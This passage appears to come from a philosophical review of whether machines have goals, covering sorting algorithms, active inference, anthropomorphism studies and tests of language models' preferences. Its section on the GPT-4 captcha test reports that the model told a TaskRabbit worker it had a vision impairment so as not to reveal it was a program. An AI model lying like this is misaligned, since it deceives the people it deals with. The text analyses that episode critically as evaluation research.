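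This argument would also deny that Romeo ever makes a detour. If we measure his distance from Juliet along the route he has to walk, he gets closer with every step, even when he walks away from her to find a ladder. So moving away from a goal, by some measure, doesn't distinguish Romeo from the filings. He is different because he takes another route if there is a wall and the direct route if there isn't. A bubble cell blocked by an immovable neighbour doesn't try another way past it.

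### Clustering

The other unexpected result came from mixing the rules. Zhang and colleagues gave each cell one of two rules at random and measured how often neighbouring cells followed the same rule. This figure was about 0.5 at the start, as expected from random assignment, and again at the end, because the final order depends only on the numbers. In between, cells with the same rule tended to cluster, although no cell could detect which rule it or its neighbours were following.

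As a control, the researchers repeated the experiment with cells that had different labels but followed the same rule. They also ran a version with ten copies of each number from 1 to 10, in which cells with the same number could stay clustered by rule even when the list was fully sorted.

| Rules in the mixture | Peak with one rule under two labels | Peak with two rules | Peak with two rules and repeated numbers |
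|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Selection and insertion | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The controls also peaked above 0.5, probably because any fluctuating figure has a highest point. So the effect of mixing the rules is the difference between the first two columns of figures: 0.07, 0.04 and 0.12. Zhang and colleagues report that the clustering was statistically significant.

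They also suggest that the cells cluster because those with a more efficient rule reach their places sooner. Selection cells can jump across the list, and all start with the left end as their target, while the others move one place at a time. Fast runners in a marathon likewise end up mostly among other fast runners, even if none of them cares who is nearby. This explanation fits the results with repeated numbers, where both mixtures containing selection cells were still clustered at the end. Clustering in the mixture of bubble and insertion cells, which are similarly efficient, peaked early and was the weakest.

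Even so, Zhang and colleagues write that the cells "act as though they have a strong affinity for each other", and that the clustering seems to "aim for a specific parameter value", such as 0.69. They say we need to be able to predict the properties that such behaviours "actively seek to maximize". Levin's blog post about the study is titled *What do algorithms want?*, and his lecture *Intrinsic motivation in evolved engineered and hybrid systems* discusses motivation in living things, machines and combinations of the two.

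Part of this is right. The study shows that people can know every rule in a system and still not know what it will do. Turing said the same about his own surprises, and he thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences. Zhang and colleagues sensibly recommend experimenting on systems we think we understand, and they say that there is "no magic" and that everything the cells do follows from their rules.

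But a tendency isn't a goal unless the system does something to restore the result when it is disturbed. Suppose a list with repeated numbers has finished sorting, and its cells are still clustered by rule. An experimenter breaks up a cluster by swapping a bubble cell and a selection cell that both have the value 5. The rules respond only to numbers, and every position still has the same number, so no cell moves and the cluster doesn't re-form. If she swaps a 2 and a 9 instead, bubble cells will start moving again and put the numbers back in order, unless something blocks them.

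The fact that the clustering stops at 0.69 does not show that 0.69 is a goal. A dropped pencil also comes to rest at some particular angle. To show that the angle was a goal, one would have to turn the pencil and see it turn back. The list's only well-supported goal is therefore the one its programmers gave it, and the behaviour that surprised them is little evidence of another.

### When the system itself is surprised

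A system's own surprise may be better evidence of its goals than an observer's surprise, because a system can be surprised only if it expected something else. Zhang and colleagues note that their cells cannot check whether an action had the desired effect. Each cell compares some numbers and then moves or stays where it is.

The thermostat whose thermometer sticks at 67°F has the same limitation. A person trying to warm the room would notice that the reading hadn't changed after an hour of heating, and would suspect the thermometer or the heater. The thermostat keeps heating because it stores no information about how the heater should affect the reading.

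An engineer could program the improved thermostat to predict that ten minutes of heating will raise the reading by at least one degree, and to try a second thermometer if it doesn't. The thermostat would then have an expectation that can fail, and would respond to the failure by changing how it pursues its goal. This would make it a little more persistent and strengthen the case that it represents the difference between running the heater and warming the room. The reinforcement learning programs discussed earlier also calculate the difference between expected and actual reward, though they use it to learn.

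A system can be surprised without having a goal. A program that forecasts rain can compare its forecasts with the weather and correct itself when it is wrong. Its expectations sometimes fail, but it does nothing to make the weather match them. Surprise matters to whether a system wants something when the system uses it to find another way to the same outcome.

The digger wasp that keeps inspecting her burrow is a harder case. The French entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre reported in 1879 that he had moved one wasp's cricket a short distance away forty times, each time while she was down in her burrow. Every time, she dragged it back to the entrance and went down to look again before taking it in.

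The wasp persisted in trying to get the cricket to the burrow, finding it and bringing it back forty times. But nothing she did seemed to reflect that the last thirty-nine attempts had gone wrong in the same way. Many writers have concluded that she was following a fixed routine and had no idea what it was for.

Fabre also reported that when he tried the experiment on a different colony, the wasps caught on after two or three repetitions. A wasp would then seize the cricket by its antennae and drag it into the burrow without going down first.

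In *The Sphex Story* (2013), named after the wasp's genus, the philosopher Fred Keijzer traced how the story was retold. Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made it famous as a demonstration that insect behaviour is rigid, and most retellings left out the second colony. Keijzer found that later experiments had also given mixed results, with some wasps repeating the inspection many times and others stopping. He argued that cognitive scientists should stop using the story as a clear example of mindless behaviour.

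Even when a wasp does keep repeating the inspection, the repetition is hard to interpret. A moved cricket may mean that another animal is nearby and could now be in the burrow, so it might be sensible to look again. In nature nobody moves the cricket forty times, and a wasp that always checks may lose very little by it. The wasps that stopped inspecting might have registered that their usual method was failing, or their urge to inspect might have weakened with repetition, as many animals' responses do. If the urge only weakened, they should also have skipped the inspection after several recent inspections made for some other reason, even when nobody had moved the cricket.

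Bennett requires that no single mechanism cover behaviour explained by a goal. If one simple trigger controlled the inspections that the wasp repeated forty times, this requirement would count only against explaining those inspections by a goal. She also hunts, stings, carries and digs, and her rigid inspections may still be part of a flexible way of feeding her young.

### Goals as expected observations

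One theory of the brain makes the system's surprise the basis of everything it does. According to active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, living things act so as to avoid surprising observations. Friston uses "surprise" in a technical sense. The surprisal of an observation is the negative logarithm of its probability according to the system's model:

surprisal = −ln p(o)

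Here o is the observation and p(o) is its probability under the model. Surprisal is 0 when the observation is certain and rises as the observation becomes less probable. A system usually can't calculate surprisal directly, so according to the theory it reduces free energy, a quantity that is never less than the surprisal.

The theory explains goals by treating the outcomes a creature seeks as the observations it expects. Suppose an animal's model gives feeling warm a probability of 0.99 and feeling cold a probability of 0.01. The surprisal of feeling warm is about 0.01, and that of feeling cold is about 4.6. If the animal stays out in the snow, it has an 80% chance of feeling cold, so its average surprisal is 0.8 × 4.6 + 0.2 × 0.01, or about 3.7. If it goes into its burrow, the chance is 5% and the average is about 0.24, so it chooses the burrow. In the full theory, the animal also favours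 actions that provide information, so it might first look around for the burrow.

Critics objected that a creature that tries to avoid surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, since nothing unexpected would happen to it. People and animals instead explore, play, and get bored.

In a 2012 discussion with Chris Thornton and Andy Clark, Friston replied that surprisal depends on the creature's model. Animals like us expect to eat, move around and see things, so they find sitting hungry in the dark very surprising and will leave. A creature that expected dark rooms would stay in one, as some cave animals do.

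The reply answers the objection, but it depends on using "expect" in an unusual way. An animal shut in a dark room for a week can learn what each day will be like and, on the seventh day, correctly predict that it will be hungry in the dark. In the ordinary sense nothing has surprised it, but the theory must still give its hunger a high surprisal, because otherwise the animal would have no reason to leave. So the theory needs two sets of probabilities, one for what the animal thinks will happen and another for what it is disposed to bring about. Nora can likewise be sure that the tea tin is empty and still want it to be full. The second set of probabilities functions as a desire, even if we call it an expectation.

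The same distinction applies to the stuck thermostat. One could say that it "expects" a reading of at least 70, in the sense that it acts to produce one, and that a reading of 67 therefore surprises it. But it doesn't predict what the heater will do, so it can't be surprised in the way that would lead it to check the thermometer.

There is also a risk that the theory will fit any behaviour. If an animal leaves the dark room, one can say that it expected light, and if it stays, that it expected darkness. McGregor and colleagues' description of a vending machine that "believed" it must do exactly what it did has the same problem. In *Karl Friston, Adam Goldstein, and Michael Levin discuss active inference and algorithms*, the three consider how the theory might apply to the sorting study. Saying that a bubble cell expects a smaller number on its left, and swaps to avoid the surprise of a larger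 one, only restates the cell's rule.

The theory is more informative when a researcher can work out the expectations independently of the behaviour they are meant to explain. For example, she might measure the range of temperatures in which an animal's body works properly, and predict that the animal will move whenever it is about to leave that range, even in places it has never been before. That prediction could be false. If it succeeded, her success in predicting what the animal did would be the evidence for its goal, even if neither she nor the animal had been surprised.

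## What leads people to see wants in things

Surprise may be weak evidence that a machine has a goal, but it seems to make people more likely to think it has one. Some psychological experiments suggest that people see wants in things they can't predict. Others suggest almost the opposite, that people see a goal when something takes the most efficient route, which is often the easiest to predict.

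### Shapes with motives

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made a short silent film in which two triangles and a circle move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked 34 students to write down what happened in it. Only one described it almost entirely in geometric terms. The rest described living things, usually people, and many saw the larger triangle as a bully.

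Heider later wrote that the film is chaos to a viewer who sees only movements, but that a "unified structure" appears once the viewer sees motives. This is close to Dennett's test for a real pattern, since "the big one is chasing the little one" is much shorter than a list of the shapes' positions. But the shapes didn't want anything. The pattern was there because Heider and Simmel had animated them that way. They didn't compare the film with one in which the shapes drifted at random, so we can't tell from their result which features of the movement made people see motives.

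### Unpredictable gadgets

Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, quote Heider's remark to support a theory of why people do this. They think people have a basic desire to understand, predict and control their surroundings, which psychologists call effectance motivation. People know a lot about human minds and very little about most gadgets, so they can make sense of a gadget by imagining that it has a mind. If so, people should ascribe minds more readily to things that are hard to predict, and also when they have a reason to care about predicting them.

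The researchers first asked students about their own computers. Among 49 students, those whose computers went wrong more often were more likely to say that the computer seemed to have a mind of its own. The correlation was 0.52, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Another 63 students rated whether their computers behaved as if they had beliefs and desires, and the correlation between these ratings and how often the computers went wrong was 0.34. But students who knew little about computers might have had more trouble with them and also been more willing to describe them this way.

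Waytz and colleagues therefore varied predictability themselves. They gave people descriptions of 30 robotic gadgets, including Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. Some people read that they could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on them when they pressed snooze. Others read only that it would do one or the other. In a second version, people rated similar gadgets while in a brain scanner.

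In another experiment, visitors to a Chicago museum used a computer to ask a robot called Asimo ten yes-or-no questions. Its answers were random. For some visitors it said yes five times and no five times, and for others it gave the same answer eight times out of ten. In the last experiment, people watched videos of a robot that stopped before it finished each action. Some earned a dollar every time they correctly predicted what it would do next, while the others just watched.

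| Experiment | People | Scale | Unpredictable, or paid to predict | Comparison | Reported effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gadgets | 32 | 1 to 7 | 2.02 | 1.69 | d = 1.03 |
| Gadgets, in a scanner | 23 | 1 to 5 | 2.73 | 1.58 | d = 1.36 |
| Asimo's answers | 55 | 1 to 5 | 1.87 | 1.57 (mostly yes), 1.26 (mostly no) | r = 0.34 |
| Paid predictions | 63 | 1 to 7 | 2.20 | 1.65 | d = 0.56 |

The ratings average answers to questions on topics such as intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions, except in the scanner, where people were asked only whether the gadget had a mind of its own. An effect size d is usually the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much the ratings vary. The figure of 1.03 overstates the effect on the gadgets, because the two averages differ by only about a third of a standard deviation. Outside the scanner, all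 the averages were near the bottom of the scale, and most people thought that even an unpredictable gadget hardly had a mind.

The wording may also explain part of the effect. People say that a shopping trolley has "a mind of its own" when it doesn't go where they push it. The experiment that asked only about this phrase got the highest ratings, perhaps partly because people took it to mean only that a gadget didn't do what they wanted.

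Waytz and colleagues take the scans as evidence that people were not just speaking figuratively when they attributed minds to the gadgets. The medial prefrontal cortex, which people use to think about other people's minds, was more active when participants rated the unpredictable gadgets. Waytz and colleagues acknowledge that this area has other functions, including registering errors in prediction. They answer that its activity rose and fell with that of a wider network involved in thinking about minds. However, that network is also active when people are resting.

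The experiment with payments is better evidence for the proposed motive, because everybody saw the same robot do the same things. But the people who could earn money also rated the robot as slightly more efficient, though that difference could have been due to chance. Overall, the payments didn't raise the ratings of its mental qualities significantly more than the ratings of its other qualities.

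In a last experiment, 42 people described a puppy, a robot, an alarm clock and some moving shapes, two of them as though they had human minds and the other two objectively. People felt slightly better able to understand and predict the things they had described in human terms. But the researchers didn't check whether their predictions were more accurate, which is what matters on the pattern view.

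### Losing control

The gadget descriptions varied control as well as predictability, since the owner can program the predictable Clocky but not the unpredictable one. Barrett and Johnson (2003), in *The role of control in attributing intentional agency to inanimate objects*, had already studied control with real objects. People who didn't control the movements of a set of marbles used more language that ascribed intentions to the marbles than people who did. Waytz and colleagues point out that counting such words doesn't rule out that people without control simply talked more.

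Later experiments with imperfect robots have had mixed results. In 2013 Maha Salem and colleagues found that 62 people judged a robot more human-like when its gestures sometimes didn't match what it was saying. In 2017 Nicole Mirnig and colleagues had a robot make mistakes while giving people instructions. People liked it more than a robot that made no mistakes, but didn't rate it as significantly more human-like.

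If unpredictability makes people see minds, showing them what a robot is about to do should make them see less of a mind in it. *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction* (2025) describes an experiment with 42 people in which some robots had eyes or arrows that showed where the arm would move next. The signals made no significant difference to how human-like people found the robot, or how much of a mind they thought it had. But this was a weak test, because the groups were small and 20 of the 28 people who saw the signals said they never or only sometimes used them.

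### A robot that cheats

A robot that cheats at a game is surprising, but its behavior isn't random. In 2010 Elaine Short and colleagues programmed a humanoid robot called Nico to play rock-paper-scissors. Hart, one of the researchers, explains in the lecture slides *Autonomous Intelligent Robotics* that each game lasted 20 rounds and that the robot cheated some players in three of them, either by announcing the wrong result or by changing its hand after seeing the player's.

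Players attributed more mental states to the robot when it cheated than when it played fairly. They tended to think it was malfunctioning when it made a false announcement, and really cheating when it changed its hand. But the robot also moved more when it changed its hand, which might have made it seem more alive.

Alexandru Litoiu and colleagues tested this in 2015 with 83 people. Their robot changed its hand in every group. In one group, the change turned the robot's loss into a win. In the others, it turned a win into a loss, or a win or loss into a tie. People were more likely to report the change, and far more likely to protest, when it made the robot win.

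A goal can explain this difference, but extra movement can't. A robot trying to win would change only a losing hand, whereas a faulty robot would be as likely to throw away a win as to steal one. However, people can notice and protest a change without ascribing a want to the robot, and they may pay more attention to a change that makes them lose the round. Experiments by Carey Morewedge, one of Waytz's co-authors, suggest that people are also more likely to think an intentional agent caused an event if the event was bad.

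### Babies and the shortest way round

Babies can't answer questions, so researchers measure how long they look at things. A baby who has watched the same event many times gets bored, then looks longer at something that seems new or unexpected. Beier and Carey (2013) cite a 1995 experiment of this kind as evidence that children under two use goals to make sense of what they see.

In that experiment, György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues showed twelve-month-old babies an animation in which a small circle jumped over a wall to reach a large circle. When the babies had lost interest, the researchers took the wall away. The small circle then either made the same jump or went straight to the large circle. The babies looked longer at the jump, even though they had seen it many times and the straight path was new to them. They seem to have expected the circle to take the shortest available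 route.

For other babies, the wall had stood out of the way from the beginning, so the jump had never served any purpose. These babies didn't look longer at the jump in the test. This suggests that the first group had taken the jump as a way of getting to the large circle, and hadn't merely noticed that the wall had gone.

A 2017 study by Shari Liu and colleagues looked more directly at wants. Ten-month-old babies watched a character that would jump a higher wall to reach one companion than to reach another. When the character could get to both easily, the babies looked longer if it chose the one it had made less effort to reach. They seem to have used the character's effort to work out which companion it wanted more.

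Other experiments by Csibra and his colleagues have found similar expectations in younger babies, but looking times vary a lot and most such studies are small. In 2024 a group of 37 laboratories reported that they couldn't repeat a famous finding that babies prefer a shape that helps another shape up a hill to one that pushes it down. Although that finding concerns whom babies like rather than whether they see goals, the failure to repeat it is a reason for caution about infant research in general.

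### Unexpected movements that make sense

The experiments with gadgets and babies seem to conflict. The circle that goes straight to its target is easy to predict, whereas the gadgets got higher ratings when they were unpredictable. One explanation for both results is that people ascribe a want to something when its behaviour is unexpected for a mechanism of that kind but expected given some goal. For example, people wouldn't normally expect a circle to jump, but they would if it were trying to reach another circle and there was a wall in the way.

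On this view, people may look for a want in a thing because it is unpredictable, but seeing one makes the thing more predictable. *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds* (2024) similarly explains that people who ascribe goals to something assume it will be rational, predictable and consistent.

Several results fit this explanation. Shapes in a film don't normally stop and turn when another shape approaches, but they would if they were afraid of it. A robot doesn't normally change its hand halfway through a round, but it would if it wanted to win. In 2009 Tao Gao, George Newman and Brian Scholl had people watch discs moving on a screen and say whether one was chasing another. People easily saw the chase when the pursuer headed more or less straight for its target. When its direction varied more, and so was less predictable, they had much more trouble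 seeing that it was trying to catch anything.

The Asimo result is harder to fit in. The robot answered at random, so no goal could have made its answers easier to predict, but people gave it slightly higher ratings when it said yes and no equally often. Perhaps the even mixture made it look as if the robot was considering each question, while a robot that kept saying no seemed stuck. If so, the supposedly unpredictable robot would have seemed more purposeful because its answers made more sense. Waytz and colleagues suspect that the robot's answers affected how predictable it seemed depending on how well they suited the questions, but they didn't measure this.

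Clocky can't be explained the same way, because people knew only that it would do one of two things. Here the two lines of research may be measuring different things, since free will and a mind of one's own suggest freedom from anybody's control, whereas a goal suggests a direction. According to *The Impact of Human–Robot Synchronization on Anthropomorphization* (2019), the theory behind the gadget experiments is that unpredictability makes a thing seem autonomous, which leads people to ascribe other human qualities to it. But a gadget that acts at random could seem autonomous without seeming to want anything in particular.

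A better test would vary both things at once. Researchers could show people a robot crossing a room to a ball, and change how often it turns and whether the turns take it round obstacles. They could then ask separately whether the robot has a mind of its own and what, if anything, it wants. If the reconciliation is right, people will most often say the robot wants the ball when its turns are unexpected but all help it get there. Turns that lead nowhere might make people say it has a mind of its own, but shouldn't make them say it wants the ball.

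### What people know about the workings

None of the experiments described so far varied how much people knew about the mechanism. *Exploring the balance between functionality and aesthetics* (2025) includes unknown or unobservable mechanisms among the sources of uncertainty that should make people see robots as more human. But not knowing how something works is different from being unable to predict what it will do, so evidence about one isn't necessarily evidence about the other.

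Only a few studies have changed what people knew, mostly by telling them who was in control. Somanader, Saylor and Levin (2011), in *Remote control and children's understanding of robots*, found that four- and five-year-olds attributed fewer properties of living things to a robot after seeing someone operate it by remote control. The children seem to have treated its purposeful movement as weaker evidence of life once they knew a person was controlling it.

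Adults responded differently in an experiment described in *Anthropomorphism of Robots* (2019). The researchers told some people that a robot in a video could act on its own, and told others that somebody in another room was controlling it. People were more likely to describe the controlled robot as friendly or rude, although the researchers had expected them to see the independent robot as more human. The participants may have been describing the operator, who really could be friendly or rude. Neither study explained how a robot that acts on its own chooses what to do.

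Another approach is to compare people who already know different amounts about robots. In 2019 Serena Marchesi and colleagues showed 106 people pictures of a humanoid robot and asked them to choose between a mechanical explanation and one based on its thoughts and wants. The average score was about 41 on a scale from 0 (entirely mechanical) to 100. Cecilia Roselli and colleagues later gave the same test to people trained in robotics and people trained in psychotherapy, and the roboticists leaned more toward mechanical explanations. This fits Turing's 1948 remark about the observer's training, though people who prefer mechanical explanations may also be more likely to study robotics.

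*We Do Not Anthropomorphize a Robot Based Only on Its Cover* (2023), a review of 134 experiments, cites evidence that people with more experience of robots see them as less human. It also warns that researchers' methods vary too much to generalise easily. Some studies measure what people literally believe, while others measure how they talk. In a survey that Waytz and colleagues cite, 79% of people said they scolded their computers and 73% said they cursed them, but many would presumably deny that a computer can be ashamed.

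Experience of chatbots may have a different effect. In 2024 Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming reported a survey of 300 American adults. About two-thirds thought ChatGPT might have some conscious experience, and people who used it more gave it higher ratings for consciousness. Chatbot users often see a lot of fluent conversation and learn little about how the model produces it, whereas people who use robots often see them get stuck. It is also possible that people who already thought ChatGPT had a mind were keener to talk to it.

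Ascribing a want can also make people suspicious. A person who wonders what the catch is in an offer has usually assumed that whoever made it wants something. In *The Role of Agent’s Anthropomorphism in Shaping Phantom Costs*, Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026) discuss the hidden drawbacks that people imagine when an offer seems too generous. They recommend designing human-like robots carefully to minimize such suspicions.

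### The captcha story

A well-known story about GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023, shows how much seeing wants in a machine can depend on what the storyteller leaves out. According to the magazine Nautilus, the historian Yuval Noah Harari told it on American television in 2024. In his version, OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 could solve captchas, the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out. GPT-4 couldn't, so it went to TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for small jobs, and asked a worker to help. The worker asked if it was a robot. GPT-4 said it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the captcha.

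The Alignment Research Center, which ran the test, had told GPT-4 to hire a person, though anyone who hears this will naturally think that GPT-4 wanted to get past the captcha and came up with the idea itself. The researchers had also told it that it had a TaskRabbit account, and had given it a credit card and the name Mary Brown. They dealt with the worker on its behalf. When it lost track of the task, they reminded it that it couldn't solve captchas and that the worker could.

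Someone who learns where the goal and the plan came from has a reason to stop thinking that GPT-4 came up with either, even though she knows no more than before about how GPT-4 works. The reminder matters too, because persistence is one of the main signs of a goal, and some of the persistence here came from the researchers.

The lie is harder to explain away, since the instructions quoted in Nautilus didn't tell GPT-4 to claim that it had trouble seeing. The article treats the excuse as a statistically likely reply, because many people with impaired vision have complained online about captchas. That may well be where GPT-4 got the excuse, but it also helped with the task, and admitting to being a program might not have. According to OpenAI, when the researchers asked the model to reason aloud, it wrote that it shouldn't reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse.

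This is some evidence that the lie was directed at the given goal, but it comes from one conversation. Researchers could test this further by repeating the conversation with a worker who said he preferred to work for programs. If GPT-4 still claimed to have trouble seeing, the excuse would look like a stock reply. If it told that worker the truth and lied only to suspicious workers, it would be much more plausible that GPT-4 was choosing its answers to get the captcha solved.

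The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Nautilus that people imagine chatbots have an instinct to preserve themselves because chatbots use language so effectively. She points out that nobody worries that the video generator Sora will try to avoid being switched off before it finishes a video. If she is right, fluent language makes people see wants in a machine whether or not its behaviour is surprising or efficient.

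### When to distrust an ascription

Experiments like these can show when people ascribe wants, but to test whether people are right, researchers need cases in which they already know the answer. In a 2005 study, the anthropologist Clark Barrett and colleagues asked people to steer shapes around a screen with aims such as chasing, courting or guarding, then showed the movements to others. Adults in Germany and in Shuar villages in Ecuador recognised the aims much more often than they would have by guessing. So people can be good at recognising wants from movement when someone with those wants is producing it.

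Philosophers usually disagree about whether a machine wants anything. Asimo is an exception, because a generator of random answers has no wants on any account based on behaviour, learning, feeling or survival. Any want that people saw in it was a mistake, but a fairly small one, since the average rating in the evenly mixed condition was 1.87 on a scale that starts at 1.

The more often people see wants in things that have none, the less we should trust their judgment that something has wants. Nobody knows the real figures for machines, but suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a certain machine wants something. We then learn that most people who watch it say it does. If people say this about 90% of machines that have wants and 60% of machines that don't, their opinion should raise our estimate only to about 14%. If the second figure is 10% instead, their opinion should raise our estimate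 to 50%.

We should be most suspicious of the belief that a machine wants something when the cause of that belief has nothing to do with the machine. In the payment experiment, the robot was the same for everyone, so the difference in the ratings came from the people. Waytz and colleagues also cite findings that lonely people are more likely to see gadgets as human, and that people with a strong desire for control see dogs that way. Someone who starts to think her printer wants to annoy her when she has a deadline probably thinks so because of the deadline.

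Taking an efficient route round an obstacle is a better sign, because on most accounts it is related to having a goal. It still misled the babies, since the circle in the animation was a drawing and the animators had decided in advance how it would respond to the wall. A machine could mislead an adult in the same way if its designers had anticipated every obstacle she saw it meet. She could check by giving it an obstacle they hadn't anticipated. If it got round that as well, she would have good evidence that it had a goal, though someone who thinks that wanting requires feeling or a stake in survival would not yet say that it wanted anything.

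People's tendency to see too many wants in things doesn't show that any particular machine lacks them. People can also see too few. An engineer used to explaining robots mechanically may keep doing so even when those explanations no longer predict much of what a machine does.

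## What tests of present AI systems show

People can form an impression of what a language model wants by watching it. Researchers can also ask a model the same question thousands of times, change one detail and ask again, or record its internal activity while it answers. In the last few years they have used these methods to look for beliefs, preferences and goals.

### Representing the world and acting on it

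In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein say that to have beliefs and desires, a language model needs inner states that represent the world and dispositions to act that are stable enough for goals to explain what it does. In the version published in 2026, they conclude that language models have robust representations, but that it is still an open question whether they have these dispositions.

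One of their main examples of representation is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. The training data contained only lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", with no mention of a board. The researchers then trained probes, which are small separate programs that predict some fact using only the activity inside a model. The probes predicted whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%.

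A probe might succeed by working out the board for itself from traces of the moves. To rule this out, the researchers changed the model's activity so that, according to the probe, a square held a disc of the other colour. The model then chose moves that suited the altered board. It also played equally well after an opening that the researchers had left out of its training, so it hadn't just memorised games. This is good evidence that the model keeps track of the board and uses that record to choose moves. But the model had learned to continue lists of moves, so these results aren't evidence that it wanted to win.

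Goldstein and Levinstein look first at simple economic games for evidence of dispositions to act. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and neither gets anything if the other rejects it. In a 2024 study by Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues, GPT-4 asked for a smaller share as the responder if it had already played the proposer. Goldstein and Levinstein call this kind of behaviour suggestive but not decisive. They are more impressed by agents that write software, which can divide a large task into parts, run tests and change their plans when something fails.

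They also give three reasons for caution about agents. An agent's goal comes from its user, it starts each session with no memory of earlier ones, and its training may have produced only shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt. The user's role is a weak reason for doubt, since Dennett's survival robot also got its goals from somebody else. The lack of memory seems weak too, because a person with severe amnesia can still want a cup of tea. The worry about shallow tendencies is more serious, and Goldstein and Levinstein think that instability is potentially the strongest objection. If a slight change in a question can make a model behave very differently, it is hard to see its behaviour as serving one goal.

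### Do models have stable preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found much more stability than this objection suggests. They tested 23 language models, 18 open-source and 5 proprietary. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", then showed each model two descriptions at a time and asked which outcome it would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked about each pair several times and in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would be counted as having no preference.

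They then tried to explain all of a model's choices by giving each outcome a utility, a number for how much the model values it. To allow for inconsistent answers, each utility has an average, μ, and a variance, σ², which measures how much it fluctuates. The probability of choosing outcome x over outcome y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ turns the expression in brackets into a probability using the normal distribution, or bell curve. If the averages are 2 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, the expression equals 1, so the model should choose x about 84% of the time. Utilities calculated this way predicted choices better in larger models.

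Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers, for example, a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a piano, and a piano to a parrot. The three choices can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so a model that chose at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time. The largest models produced cycles less than 1% of the time.

Some results suggest that the utilities also reflect how one thing leads to another. In 20 scenarios, a starting situation could lead to either of two endings. Larger models tended to value the starting situation according to how likely it was to lead to the better ending, as Nora does with a trip to the kitchen. The effect disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest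 utility more than 60% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". They also calculated how much of one thing a model would give up for another and reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether results like this depend on how one asks. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. In one experiment they asked 180 questions from international opinion surveys, then reversed the order of the possible answers or asked for the number of an answer instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the answers of people in different countries.

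In another experiment, the models judged pairs of job applicants' letters that expressed opposite cultural values. Asking the models to give reasons before rating the letters had a large effect when one letter took a long-term view and the other a short-term one, but almost none when the letters differed in their attitude to hierarchy. This is less damaging than the effect of reordering answers, since people also sometimes change their minds when they have to give reasons.

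Khan and colleagues then repeated the comparison of lives with GPT-4o. When they offered four answers, each favouring one country's people over another's, the model ranked the countries unequally. When they added a fifth, "No preference", it chose that for every pair of the 11 countries.

GPT-4o may have no preference between the countries, in which case the ranking appeared only because the model had to choose. Alternatively, training may have taught it to give the neutral answer to any sensitive question without removing whatever produced the ranking. A better test would still allow the neutral answer but offer unequal numbers of lives. GPT-4o should save one Japanese person over five Americans if it values one Japanese life as much as ten American ones, and should save the five if it values all lives equally.

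The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because Mazeika and colleagues averaged over repeated answers, and an average can be orderly even if single answers vary a lot. By Dennett's standard, a noisy pattern is real if it helps predict the answers. But the exchange rate between American and Japanese lives is poor evidence of a want, because it did not predict GPT-4o's answers when the model had one more option.

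Preferring an outcome is also different from wanting it. In most of these tests, a model only states which of two outcomes it prefers and can do nothing to bring either about. Someone who says in a survey that she would like a parrot, but never tries to get one when she easily could, probably doesn't want one very much.

### How hard does a model pursue a goal?

To find out whether a system pursues anything, researchers need to measure what it does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure based on Dennett's intentional stance. The researcher supposes that the system has a certain goal and works out how probable this makes each of its actions. She then compares these predictions with guessing at random:

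score = average of [ln p(action) − ln(1/n)]

Here p(action) is the probability that the goal assigns to the action the system took, and n is the number of actions it could have taken. The researcher assumes whichever level of competence predicts the system's actions best, so a system can have a goal even if it often makes mistakes.

In their example, a mouse has a piece of cheese either to its left or to its right. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Guessing, with a probability of 0.5 for each direction, gives ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two actions, and one that moved at random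 would score 0.

The measure resembles the comparison between a robot that seeks a lamp and one that always goes east, but it compares the goal only with random behaviour, not with simpler rules. A thermostat that always switches the heater correctly therefore gets the highest possible score. So does a mouse that always runs away from the cheese, because the position of the cheese predicts its movements perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

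If the researcher doesn't know the goal, she can try a range of goals and use the one that best predicts the system's behaviour. But if the range includes goals like "do exactly what it did", every deterministic system will get a perfect score, which is the triviality problem again. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds conceptual and technical problems in the definition and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The score does depend on which goals and actions the researcher considers. But once she has chosen them, anyone who does the calculation will get the same answer, and some choices will predict new behaviour better than others. So the score can be informative, but only about how one goal compares with the alternatives she tried.

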